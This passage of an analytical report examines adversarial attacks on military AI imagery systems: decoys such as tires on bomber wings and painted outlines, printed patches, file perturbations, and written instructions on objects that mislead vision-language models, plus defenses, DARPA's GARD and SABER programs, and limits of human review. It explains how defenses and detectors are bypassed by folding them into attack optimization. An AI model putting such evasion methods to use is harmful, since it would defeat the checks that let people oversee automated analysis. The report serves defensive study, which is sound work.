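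A year later, Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that when a plane seen from above has tires on its wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane." The headline of The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presents this as US confirmation of Russia's purpose, which goes further than her words. Business Insider noted that she did not specifically mention the Russian aircraft, and Russia has given no explanation, according to SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*. Moore was talking about computer vision models, while a missile that matches images may use older software that fails in other ways.

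Her remark is still the best public evidence that tires disturb such models, although she gave no success rate and named no model. Russia kept up the practice. DroneXL (2024), citing The Barents Observer, reported up to 20 tires on each wing of Tu-95MS bombers at the Arctic base of Olenya. This continued use is weak evidence that the tires work, because old tires cost so little that Russia would lose almost nothing if they failed.

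Russia has also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, and a submarine outline with a fake sail has appeared at a naval base. The War Zone infers that the outlines are meant to confuse imaging seekers and draw them away from real targets. Its article cites no official or analyst who measured their effect on software. A painted outline has no height, so a radar image would show flat ground. In a thermal image, the paint would disappear if it had the same temperature and emissivity as the tarmac.

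In August 2024, General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said that an inflatable F-35 would not be enough because advanced algorithms would discount it immediately. He said a decoy would also have to imitate the real aircraft's signature and "pattern of life," meaning the activity around it. This was an expert opinion about what opponents can do, and he cited no test. His claim is more plausible for software that combines several sensors and many days of images than for a detector that looks at one photograph, which has little basis for rejecting an inflatable that looks like an F-35 at the camera's resolution.

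Zhang and colleagues at RAND noted that enough false alarms from decoys could force Blue to ignore its AI, but that each decoy Blue identifies becomes a training example for the next version of the software.

### How the methods compare

The table compares these methods with perturbations and patches made with gradients. The costs are rough judgments, and the range given for the written instruction is for a message on a small object.

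| Method | Knowledge needed | Main cost | Range | Visible to people | After the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation in a file | Weights or a good surrogate | Computing, delivery of the file | Any | Barely | Often weaker, may survive if the encoder stays |
| Printed patch | Usually the weights | Computing, printing | Tens of meters in drone tests | Yes | Uncertain, varies between models |
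| False label | What the operator is looking for | Paint | As far as the letters are legible | Yes, but may look normal | Likely to work on other models that read |
| Written instruction | The model's name or task helps | Paper or paint | A few meters | Yes, and suspicious | Worked on most of ten models |
| Tires on aircraft | None | Old tires | Not measured | Yes | Not measured |
| Painted outline or inflatable | What the real object looks like | Paint or a fabricated decoy | As far as the real object is recognizable | Yes, but may pass as real | Likely to work while it resembles the object |

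For the same landing test, Burbano and colleagues used the weights of LLaVA-1.6 to compute a patch. It succeeded in 10 percent of cases when it covered 5.5 percent of the image and in 40 percent when it covered 64 percent. Their signs did better without any weights, but on different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. When they used InternVL's weights to optimize a sign's colors and position, the results were essentially the same as without the weights.

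A decoy may keep working when the model changes, but the defender can train the next model on it. Moore's concern was speed. If retraining takes six months, the opponent can replace the tires with something else the day after the new model arrives. A gradient-made patch takes longer to replace, since someone must first obtain or imitate the new model.

### Hiding the object or hiding the attack

RAND concluded that an opponent who wants to hide something often has cheaper, more practical and more effective methods than adversarial attacks. Its speech tests and the results for plain decals in later aerial studies mostly support this, but RAND did not test a tarpaulin or a false label on the detectors that its patches attacked.

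The main argument for computed perturbations over crude methods is that crude methods leave traces. An analyst who sees tires on a bomber knows that someone is trying to hide it, but would not notice a faint perturbation. RAND's speech tests give this some support. The team wrote that the computed noise, which was hard to detect, could be an "extremely effective concealment-style attack" if it were feasible in an operational environment.

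This advantage applies mainly to altered files and signals, since a printed patch is at least as conspicuous as a tarpaulin. A tarpaulin also hides the launcher from people, which a faint perturbation does not, and a covered truck in a military convoy attracts little suspicion. But an analyst who notices that the model missed a launcher in plain view may assume this was an ordinary error and not look for an attacker.

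## Defenses in the model and across sensors

A defense can look strong because researchers tested it only against attacks computed without it. An opponent who knows about the defense can include it in the optimization, just as patch designers include changes in size and viewing angle. Many defenses also reduce a model's accuracy on ordinary images, so a military has to weigh that loss against protection on the few images that someone has altered.

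### Training on altered images

Adversarial training adds an attacker to the training process. For each batch of images, the software computes perturbations against the model as it stands, then adjusts the weights so that the model reads the altered images correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote this in their 2017 paper as one problem inside another:

minimize over *w* the average of [ max *L*(*f*(*x* + δ; *w*), *y*) ], subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every *i*

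Here *w* stands for the weights, and the maximum is over δ. If the software takes ten attack steps per image, each update needs 11 passes through the model instead of one.

Engineers can harden a VLM's encoder in the same way without changing the language model. They search for the perturbation that moves an image's vectors farthest from their original values, then train the encoder to keep the vectors close to those values. This addresses the encoder attacks that transfer well between VLMs. But an encoder hardened against perturbations of up to 4/255 can still fail at 16/255, and the training may do little against patches or painted words.

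*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the benefits and drawbacks of defending a classifier. The researchers computed perturbations on one undefended classifier, with a budget of 16/255, and tested them on seven other undefended classifiers and five defended ones. The table shows the share of 1,000 altered pictures that each target misclassified. GRA is a newer attack that transfers much better than the basic one.

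| Defense | Basic attack | GRA |
|---|---|---|
| None (average of seven classifiers) | 19.6% | 71.7% |
| Adversarial training | 39.7% | 49.7% |
| Randomized smoothing | 26.2% | 43.1% |
| HGD | 5.9% | 73.6% |
| NRP | 42.3% | 75.4% |
| DiffPure | 8.7% | 41.3% |

The adversarially trained classifier got about 40 percent of the pictures wrong under the basic attack and under several others that did far more damage to undefended models. It most likely gets nearly that many wrong without any attack. If so, GRA adds only about 10 points to its error rate, compared with 52 for the undefended classifiers. On these figures, the adversarially trained classifier would make fewer mistakes overall only if more than roughly half of all incoming pictures were altered. However, this calculation treats all mistakes as equal, and an opponent would alter the pictures of its launchers, where mistakes matter more.

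Randomized smoothing adds different random noise to many copies of a picture, labels each copy, and returns the most common label. It did well here, but the model has to run once for every copy. None of the attacks in the table had access to the defended models' weights. An attacker who stole a hardened model could run projected gradient descent on it directly and would do more damage.

### Cleaning the picture first

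HGD and NRP are networks trained to remove perturbations before the classifier processes the image. Against GRA, they did slightly worse than no defense. DiffPure did much better. It adds enough noise to mask a perturbation, then uses an image generator to remove the noise. This takes a lot of computing for a live video feed.

The best evidence on cleaning images for VLMs comes from the October 2026 paper by Jia and colleagues. They tested JPEG compression, coarser colors, a median filter and three more elaborate methods on six commercial models. Total-variation minimization keeps a random selection of pixels and fills in the rest as smoothly as possible. ComDefend compresses the image with one small network and rebuilds it with another. DISCO predicts each pixel's clean color from its surroundings.

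| Cleaning method | Jia and colleagues' attack | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 69.0% |
| Total-variation minimization | 73.7% | 56.7% |
| ComDefend | 61.8% | 39.3% |
| DISCO | 58.7% | 38.2% |

Even the best of the six methods left the newer attack working more than half the time, and the attack's average success rate across all six was 68.8 percent. The rates also don't measure how well the models described unaltered pictures after cleaning. An attack counted as failed in this test if the model didn't describe the attacker's target. If cleaning turns a launcher into a vague gray vehicle, the attack has failed, but the analyst still doesn't learn about the launcher.

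Jia and colleagues optimized their attack to survive changes in brightness and color, but not any of these cleaning steps. An attacker who expected a median filter could add it to the optimization, and similar attacks have worked before. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied nine recently published defenses, including total-variation minimization, and defeated six completely and one partly. Where a cleaning step had no usable gradient, they used a simple approximation of it in the backward pass. Cleaning is worth using against attackers who don't know about it, because it takes little compute and needs no retraining, but a defender can't rely on it against attackers who do.

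### Detecting altered inputs

A defender can try to detect the perturbation rather than remove it, and send flagged images to a person. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten published detectors and bypassed all of them by adding the detector to the attack's loss function, so that the optimized images fooled both the model and the detector. Fooling both can require a larger perturbation, which people may notice.

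Altered pictures are rare, so most of the pictures a detector flags can be false alarms even when the attacker knows nothing about the detector. Suppose an agency collects 100,000 pictures a day, ten of them altered, and its detector catches 90 percent of altered pictures and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Analysts would receive about 1,009 flagged pictures, of which nine were altered. A detector makes more sense for a few hundred pictures that already matter, such as those cited in a report.

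A flag also doesn't establish that someone attacked the system. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, which summarizes a September 2026 study for the British Foreign Office, finds that governments could miscalculate because attacks are hard to tell from ordinary malfunctions. It recommends reviews after significant incidents. The study worked through five scenarios and didn't test any detectors.

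### Guarantees against patches

Certified defenses come with a proof. One method for classifiers shows the model only a narrow vertical strip of the picture at a time and counts the labels. In an image 336 pixels wide, a strip 19 pixels wide can start at any of 336 columns, wrapping around at the edge, so the model casts 336 votes. A patch 50 pixels wide can touch at most

50 + 19 − 1 = 68

of the strips. In the worst case, the attacker takes each of these votes from the winning label and gives it to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by 2 × 68 = 136. If "truck" gets 250 votes and the next label 60, the lead is 190, and no patch of that width can change the answer. The guarantee holds wherever the attacker puts the patch and even if they have the weights.

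The method works poorly on overhead images because the classifier has to recognize everything from strips that show less than 6 percent of the picture. A car 13 pixels wide appears in only 31 of the 336 strips, so the classifier would label most strips as background even without an attack. The defender also has to assume a maximum patch size, and no proof helps if the patch covers the features that identify the vehicle. Because the method counts votes for a fixed list of labels, engineers could certify a VLM's answer to a yes-or-no question such as "Is there a launcher?", but not a free description.

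### RAND's spare models, scrambled pixels and several scales

Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested a defense for when a model's weights are stolen. Blue splits its training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, fields one and keeps the others in reserve. If Blue learns that someone has stolen the fielded model's weights, it switches to a spare, and Red's perturbations then have to transfer to the spare to work.

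On the small CIFAR-10 images, a single model trained on all the data was 18 percent accurate under a black-box attack, while three models each trained on a third of the data were only 10 to 12 percent accurate. The single model was 8 percent accurate when Red had its weights. Switching to a spare trained on a third of the data therefore gains 2 to 4 points after a theft, but splitting the data loses 6 to 8 points if no theft happens. By these numbers, keeping spares is worthwhile only if Blue puts the chance of a white-box attack at 60 to 80 percent or more. RAND similarly concluded that the method may be advisable only when such an attack is very likely.

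Random guessing among ten labels would get 10 percent right, so none of these models was useful under attack. The test is good evidence that splitting the data weakens each model, but only weak evidence of how well spares protect a larger system. Blue could avoid the split by training every spare on all the data from different random starting points. But when Red trained its own copy of Blue's model with the same data and design, Red's attack still cut Blue's accuracy to 10 percent, so a perturbation that fools one such spare would probably fool the others.

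The RAND team also scrambled the pixels before the model read them, in a way that Red would find hard to copy. This made attacks much less effective but lowered Blue's accuracy by 20 percent, because image models recognize things from patterns among neighboring pixels and scrambling moves those pixels apart. RAND uses "percent" elsewhere to mean percentage points, so the accuracy probably fell from 73 to about 53 percent.

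The researchers write that scrambling the pixels works however much Red knows about the model, but it depends on Red not knowing the scrambling order. Someone who steals the weights from a captured drone would probably find the order on the same machine, and could then compute the perturbation on scrambled images and reverse the scrambling. A public VLM encoder would also need extensive retraining, because it learned from unscrambled pictures.

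RAND recommended running detection at several scales but didn't test it. Blue would enlarge or shrink each frame, run a detector suited to each size and combine the results. Shrestha and colleagues' simulated decals mostly failed once they were less than about 47 pixels wide, which suggests why this might work. Blue could shrink a sharp frame until the pattern is too small to fool the detector, as long as the vehicle is still large enough to recognize.

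An attacker can optimize a pattern for several scales at once, though it would probably be weaker at each one. Checking extra scales also takes the defender more computing time and causes more false alarms, because a mistake at any scale can raise an alert.

RAND's reasoning doesn't necessarily apply to perturbations in a file. The pattern that van Lier and colleagues laid over video frames worked at many distances, but it stayed the same size in the frame while the vehicles got smaller. If Blue resized the frame, the pattern would change too, and their test doesn't cover that.

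### What a second sensor adds

Most computed patterns target one type of sensor. Radar passes through a printed paper patch unaffected. Aluminum stickers that change a car's appearance in infrared would hardly change its radar echo, because the steel underneath already reflects radar. To fool all three feeds in RAND's scenario, Red would have to paint the vehicle, attach reflectors and disguise or stop its radio traffic. These measures can interfere with one another, since reflectors on the hull break up a painted pattern and are easy to see in a photograph.

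RAND wrote that attacks were limited to a single type of sensor. That is no longer quite true of visible light and infrared, because both depend on the surface of the object, and *MEC-Patch* targets both at once. A camera and a radar are therefore a safer combination than a visible and an infrared camera. An attack on one sensor can also weaken a system that uses two. The experiment that manipulated thermal cameras' processing disturbed only the thermal images, but it still weakened a system that combined them with visible ones.

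How much protection several sensors give depends on the rule that combines them. Suppose that Red hides a vehicle from each of three sensors with a 60 percent chance, independently. If Blue raises an alert whenever any sensor finds the vehicle, Red has to fool all three and succeeds in 0.6³, or 22 percent, of cases. If Blue follows the majority, Red needs to fool only two:

3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 65 percent

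Red then succeeds slightly more often than against a single sensor. In general, a majority vote among independent sensors helps Blue only if Red fails against each of them more than half the time.

The strict rule gives Blue more false alarms. If each sensor independently reports a vehicle at 5 percent of empty sites, at least one of the three does so at 14 percent, but a majority does so at only 0.7 percent, which is why designers like voting. But RAND's scenario assumes only that at least one sensor picks up the object. A launcher that keeps radio silence under thick cloud could be visible to radar alone, and a majority vote would then miss it 2 to 1 without any attack.

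### The Uber crash

Zhang and colleagues use a car crash to show how several sensors can fail together. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was walking her bicycle across the road, away from a crosswalk, in an area that investigators considered adequately lit. The car had a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The camera didn't detect her until two seconds before the impact.

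The software classified each detected object as "vehicle," "pedestrian," "bicycle" or "other." It predicted where an object would go from its class and its past positions. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the pedestrian's class changed at least six times. Each time, the software treated her as a new object and deleted her past positions. Whenever it classified her as "other," it treated her as stationary.

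At a normal walking speed of about 1.3 meters per second, she would have covered about 7 meters in that time, enough to show that she was about to cross the car's path. But the software changed her classification six times, so it had an average of only 0.8 seconds, or about 1 meter of walking, before it started again. According to the accident investigators' report, Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and the new version would have avoided the collision.

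RAND inferred from the investigators' timeline that the car acted on whichever sensor reported something, rather than taking a majority vote. RAND also argues that a vote would have failed, because two of the three sensors didn't detect the pedestrian correctly. That is convincing for a vote on what the object was, since someone pushing a bicycle was an unusual case for every sensor. A vote on whether anything was there might have turned out differently. The crash shows that errors in different sensors can coincide even when nobody is trying to deceive the car, and an opponent would try to make them coincide on purpose.

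### Keeping several explanations open

RAND recommends something like a multi-hypothesis tracker instead of a vote. It keeps a list of objects and their past positions, and tries to match each new detection to an object on the list, whatever the detection's label. If the evidence is unclear, it keeps several explanations, each with a probability, and updates them as more data comes in. The Uber software instead settled on one class at a time and discarded the history.

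Take a vehicle that a drone passes three times. On every pass, an altered pattern makes the camera and the thermal sensor report a truck, while the radar reports a launcher. A vote gives "truck" 2 to 1 each time, and the radar's evidence is lost. A tracker compares how likely each report would be if the vehicle were a launcher with how likely it would be if it were a truck:

| Report | If it is a launcher | If it is a truck | Ratio |
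|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: truck | 30% | 90% | 1/3 |
| Thermal: truck | 45% | 90% | 1/2 |
| Radar: launcher | 90% | 5% | 18 |

The ratios multiply to 3, so each pass triples the odds of a launcher. If one vehicle in ten on this road is a launcher, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the probability rises from 10 percent to 25 percent after the first pass, 50 after the second and 75 after the third.

This works only if the numbers in the table account for attacks. Suppose the designers measured the camera on ordinary footage, where it mistook a launcher for a truck 1 percent of the time. The camera's ratio is then 1/90, the three ratios multiply to 1/10, and the tracker's odds on the wrong answer grow tenfold with every pass. The calculation also treats the passes as independent. If a truck carries a metal frame that the radar takes for a launcher, the radar will make the same mistake on all three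 passes, and the tracker will grow more confident without any new evidence.

A tracker also takes more design work than a vote, and an opponent who knows its weights can target the sensor with the most weight. But even with poorly chosen weights, a tracker can record disagreement between sensors, which a designer can use to trigger human review.

### What official test programs have published

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a program on such defenses called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception). According to DARPA's *GARD*, attacks need less and less knowledge of the target and hold up increasingly well against countermeasures. In 2021, DARPA released part of the program's work to the public, including Armory, a platform on which researchers can test a defense against known attacks in different scenarios (DARPA, 2021). A good score on Armory shows resistance to those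 attacks, which may not include one designed around that defense.

The program was due to wind down in fiscal 2024. According to DefenseScoop (2024), a DARPA official named Turek said that some of its tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. He also said that the program had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical attacks and added noise, though this is DARPA's own assessment of work it funded.

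Tests on real systems would also help show which published results are reliable. Zhang and colleagues reproduced many published attacks but could not reproduce others, and they suspected that some results were cherry-picked.

DARPA's current program, SABER, is meant to provide such tests by building a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the program's manager, Bastian (2025), told companies that nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings. DARPA concludes that the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown", while RAND judged many attacks infeasible. DARPA was recruiting contractors at the time and had a reason to stress how little is known, but its position is the more cautious reading of the same lack of field evidence.

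SABER's plan covers 24 months and two exercises. In one, the red team tries to slow down an autonomous ground vehicle, and in the other it tries to make an autonomous drone fail its mission. Bastian gives the measure of success as

*R* = 1 / (θ₁*P* + θ₂*T* + θ₃*C*)

where *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing the attack, and the θs are weights that add up to 1. Suppose the attack cuts a vehicle's average speed from 5 meters per second to 2, so *P* is 0.4, while *T* is 0.5, *C* is 0.6 and the weights are equal. *R* is then 2. If the team halves its preparation time, *R* rises to 2.4. That gain of 20 percent meets the program's target for the third of four experiments in each exercise, although the attack does no more damage than before. For the drone, the slides list the mission failure rate as the performance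 under attack. Taken literally, this would make *R* fall as attacks improve, so DARPA presumably means the success rate.

Parts of the program's design fit the open questions well. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will work with several levels of access, from white-box to black-box and "hidden-box," and must consider effects on multiple sensors. It must also get the attack to the system, for example by hacking a sensor or placing a patch, a step many laboratory studies skip. DARPA will experiment with how stealthy the attacks are.

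However, SABER assesses weaknesses and doesn't develop defenses, although the red team will share its findings with the units whose systems it attacks. It also leaves out foundation models and language models, although CBS News (2026) reported that Maven's operator interface relied on one during a 2026 exercise in Morocco. SABER's two exercises therefore won't show how a VLM that reads imagery for analysts would respond to an attack. They test whether machines can navigate and complete missions, so the results will apply only indirectly to software that searches satellite images.

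*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems under DARPA's SABER program. No results from the program appear to be public as of late 2026. DARPA classifies SABER at the Secret level and must approve any publication, so the success rates may never be published.

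## What human analysts catch and miss

Most plans for military AI rely on people to catch the software's mistakes, and how well this works depends on the type of mistake. If a detector reports a launcher where there is only a truck, an analyst who opens the image can reject the report in seconds. If the detector misses a launcher and analysts review only positive detections, as in RAND's scenario, nobody opens the image. If a VLM describes a launcher as a farm truck, the false sentence reads like any other, so an analyst will find the error only by comparing the description with the image.

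### Ten thousand images and 100 targets

Suppose an agency collects 10,000 images a day, 100 of which show a target. Its detector normally finds 90 of those targets, but under attack it finds only 50. Analysts review every positive detection and make no mistakes, but they recover none of the 50 missed targets because they never see those images. Their work looks as accurate as before, and they have fewer detections to review.

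The agency could also audit a random sample of the images without a detection. Leaving false alarms aside, there are 9,950 of these, so a 2 percent audit covers 199 images and can expect to find

199 × 50 / 9,950 = 1

of the missed targets. The table compares this with other choices. The fourth row assumes that 500 of the images show known bases and roads and contain 30 of the 50 missed targets.

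| What analysts open | Images | Missed targets found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Positive detections only | 50 | 0 |
| Random 2% of the rest | 199 | 1 |
| Random 20% of the rest | 1,990 | 10 |
| Random sample from likely sites | 199 | 12 |
| Everything | 10,000 | 50 |

A random audit is more useful for detecting an attack than for recovering missed targets. Without an attack, the detector misses 10 targets a day and the audit finds one of them about every five days. Under attack, the audit finds about one a day. A find on any one day is weak evidence of an attack, because it would happen on 18 percent of ordinary days. Over five days, the agency expects one find under ordinary conditions and five under attack. An alarm set at four or more finds would go off in about 2 percent of ordinary five-day periods and 73 percent of those under attack. The agency would open about 1,000 images in each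 period.

Zhang and colleagues at RAND estimate that once people have noticed an attack, they need days to weeks to develop a countermeasure, hours to send out a software update and weeks to train personnel. They don't estimate how long it takes to notice an attack, because that varies so much. On the numbers above, a small daily audit would usually keep that time to about a week.

A drop in the number of detections is a warning that takes even less work to spot. Analysts would notice a fall from 90 to 50 without opening any image, but the same fall would happen if the opponent had moved 44 of its launchers away. The audit helps distinguish an attack from a real departure, because it would not find more missed targets than usual if the launchers had left.

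Analysts could also open images that scored just below the detector's threshold. Some of the printed roof patches that Du and colleagues tested only pushed a car's score close to the threshold, so this would probably recover some vehicles. Analysts can't do this with a VLM's written caption, which normally comes without a score.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, got millions of detections a day, according to its former director, Frank Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*. At ten seconds each, reviewing two million detections would keep about 700 people busy for an eight-hour shift. The agency has more than 15,000 staff, but many of them do other work. Whitworth's successor, Bredenkamp (2026), said in *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp* that the volume of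 data the agency takes in will more than triple by fiscal 2032.

The agency has therefore looked for software to read the detections too. In *2025 HASC Testimony on National Security Space Programs*, Whitworth (2025) told Congress about pilot projects in which generative AI models sift through millions of detections and reports. If such a model decides which detections a person sees, even a false alarm may not get a human check.

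A missed target can also affect what the agency photographs next. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the software sends tip-offs to the people and systems that plan collection as well as to analysts. If the detector misses a launcher, the agency may therefore not take a second, sharper image of it.

### Rare and tiny targets

The audit calculation assumes that an analyst recognizes every target in an image they open, but targets can be very small. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Whitworth estimated that the object his agency looks for fills about 0.02 percent of the field of view, compared with about 80 percent for a traveler's face at an automated passport gate. In an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, 0.02 percent is a square about 14 pixels wide.

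People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched simulated baggage scans for tools. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the scans contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when 1 percent did. Professionals have the same problem. In a 2013 study by Karla Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed 12 percent of breast cancers when half the cases had cancer, but 30 percent when the researchers mixed the same cases into normal screening work.

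In the audit example, only one image in 199 shows a target. If the auditors miss 30 percent of the targets, the average number they find over five days under attack falls from 5 to 3.5, and the chance of reaching the threshold of four falls from 73 to about 46 percent.

Automation can make this worse by finding the easy targets and leaving people the difficult ones. *Human-On-The-Loop*, an article on automated imagery analysis by Arthur, Ayers and colleagues, most of whom work at NGA, quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who warned of this in 1983. An analyst who no longer searches ordinary images gets less practice at the skill an audit requires.

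### Following the software's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much and check its output too little. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid that usually announced important events. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it missed the event 41 percent of the time, although their instruments showed it. Students without the aid missed 3 percent of the same events. An analyst using a detector could likewise miss something visible in an image because the detector didn't flag it.

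A 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues comes closer to imagery analysis. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were 80 percent accurate when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent accurate when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent. The radiologists could see the images, so showing analysts the source image may not be enough for them to catch an AI system's mistake.

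However, rating mammograms requires fine judgment, while anyone who knows launchers would notice if one in a large, sharp picture were mislabeled as a farm truck. An analyst is more likely to defer to the software when the object is a blurred shape 14 pixels wide or could be either of two similar trucks.

There is less evidence on military and intelligence staff. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with a little knowledge of AI tended to rely on it too much, while those with the least knowledge were slightly wary of it, and the bias leveled off among people who knew more. This suggests training might help, but the participants were members of the public. *The Dangers of Overreliance* (Clark, 2025) draws on Clark's experience as an intelligence officer with special operations units,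 but it is a commentary and reports no experiment.

The best-known military case is the Patriot air defense system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. No opponent had tampered with the radar data. The crews also had very little time, so the case doesn't separate the effect of trust from the effect of time pressure.

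People can also trust automation too little. In experiments that Mary Dzindolet and colleagues published in 2003, students looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Explaining why it might make mistakes restored their trust, but also led them to rely on it when they shouldn't. RAND warned that decoys could lead Blue to ignore its AI, and distrust after seeing mistakes is one way that could happen.

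### Seconds per decision

In his 2025 keynote, Whitworth said that Army leaders wanted units to make a thousand good decisions to choose or dismiss targets in one hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. He also described a team of 20 that used Maven to match the efficiency of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. If 20 people split the thousand decisions evenly, with one person making each, they would have 72 seconds per decision, which is enough time to open an image but not to find a second source or ask a colleague.

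The pressure also arose in combat. Katrina Manson told Hendrix in April that Central Command had reported hitting about 12,000 targets in Iran since the campaign began, a thousand of them in the first 24 hours. The command also says AI has cut some processes from days or hours to seconds. These figures don't show how long anyone looked at each image.

Experiments by Stephen Rice and colleagues in the late 2000s suggest that people follow an automated aid more closely when they have less time. This can be sensible, because a person with two seconds to find a target will often do worse alone than with a good aid. But an analyst who has learned from months of ordinary footage that the software is usually right will also follow it on the few images someone has altered.

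### Whether a perturbation can fool people too

A human reviewer adds protection only if the image doesn't mislead them in the same way as the model. Two experiments have tested whether perturbations designed to fool neural networks also influence people.

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed et al., 2018) tested whether image perturbations computed to fool neural networks also mislead people. The researchers computed the perturbations against ten networks, changing each pixel value by at most 32 on a 255-point scale, and first passed the images through software that imitates the eye. Participants saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second and had to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. They chose the wrong label more often when the picture was perturbed. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers turned the perturbation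 upside down before adding it, so the errors came from its content and not just from a noisier picture.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues gave people more than a brief glimpse of two altered copies of the same picture and asked, for example, which one looked more like a cat. People chose the copy altered toward a cat more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255.

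Neither experiment shows that an analyst would mistake a launcher for a truck. In the first, people saw the pictures for about a fiftieth of the 3.6 seconds that the Army's goal would allow. In the second, people had to guess between two nearly identical pictures, and their guesses could be slightly biased even if everyone saw correctly what the pictures showed. The effect might matter more for tiny, blurred objects, where analysts often have to guess, but both studies used ordinary photographs.

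Zhang and colleagues in Zurich similarly point out that people who see a normal-looking picture have no sign that the model is responding to a different one. Their success rates measure what the models answered, not how many readers believed the answers.

### Radar, heat and sound

People have a lifetime of practice reading photographs but not radar images. An airborne radar sorts echoes by distance, so the top of a tower appears shifted toward the aircraft because it is closer than the base. If software labels a cluster of bright points a truck, most people can't tell at a glance whether the label is wrong, and even a specialist may need to compare the cluster with reference images.

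Thermal images show familiar shapes, but the same truck can look brighter than the road in the evening and darker at dawn, and many cameras let the operator swap black and white. Painted numbers, unit markings and other printed patterns usually disappear, so a reviewer usually can't read the text in the image, which is one of the best ways to check a photograph.

The main problem with checking audio is the time it takes. An analyst can check 199 photographs in about 33 minutes at ten seconds each. If the files were ten-minute recordings, the same 2 percent audit would take 33 hours, and the analyst would need to know the language. Playing only parts of each recording would be faster, but an attacker may have altered only 15 seconds, as in the tests by Chen and colleagues. A perturbation can also be hard to hear, so the analyst has to compare the words with the transcript rather than listen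 for odd sounds.

### The Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. Other outlets covered the story, including The Straits Times in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), but they all rely on CNN's four anonymous sources.

According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China with false intel*, an analyst in a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting on a ship's cargo manifest in the spring, during the war with Iran. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

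Military aircraft were already in the air when officials read the report more closely, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. They found that AI had produced its content and that it was wrong about the cargo, and called off the operation. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before and that the military had no common rules for catching AI mistakes in identifying targets.

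None of these accounts suggests that China or anyone else altered the data, and the chatbot worked from text rather than images. The episode is still a useful analogy for a false description. The analyst could have compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest, but apparently either didn't or missed the error. The standard format then hid that the conclusion came from a chatbot. According to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, it is unclear what checks the report went through before reaching the people preparing the operation.

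The officials probably looked again because they were about to send armed troops onto a Chinese ship. If the chatbot had made the opposite mistake and described real weapons parts as farm machinery, no aircraft would have taken off and nobody would have had a reason to reread the report. An opponent who alters inputs to hide something is trying to cause this second kind of mistake. Bresnick and Probasco argue that analysis based on large amounts of data makes corrupting the data a possible military strategy.

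### Intelligence that no person has handled

The US government also distributes some intelligence that no person has checked. Freedberg (2025) reported this in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, based on a public talk Whitworth gave in June 2025. Whitworth said NGA had adopted a template that frames such products with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). He said readers, including commanders and the president, needed to know that what they were looking at "has not been touched by human hands."

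The main evidence is therefore the agency director's on-the-record statements. An agency spokesperson confirmed to Breaking Defense that software generates the labels automatically, but could not release the template or its full text. Neither the transcript of Whitworth's keynote from two weeks earlier nor the agency's web page about its AI mentions the label.

"No human hands" can also mean different things. According to Whitworth, the label distinguishes products that software only sent out from those in which software also interpreted the image. In the first case, an analyst may have read the image. Whitworth gave no figures for either kind, so it's unclear how much of the agency's output reaches commanders before anyone has looked at the image.

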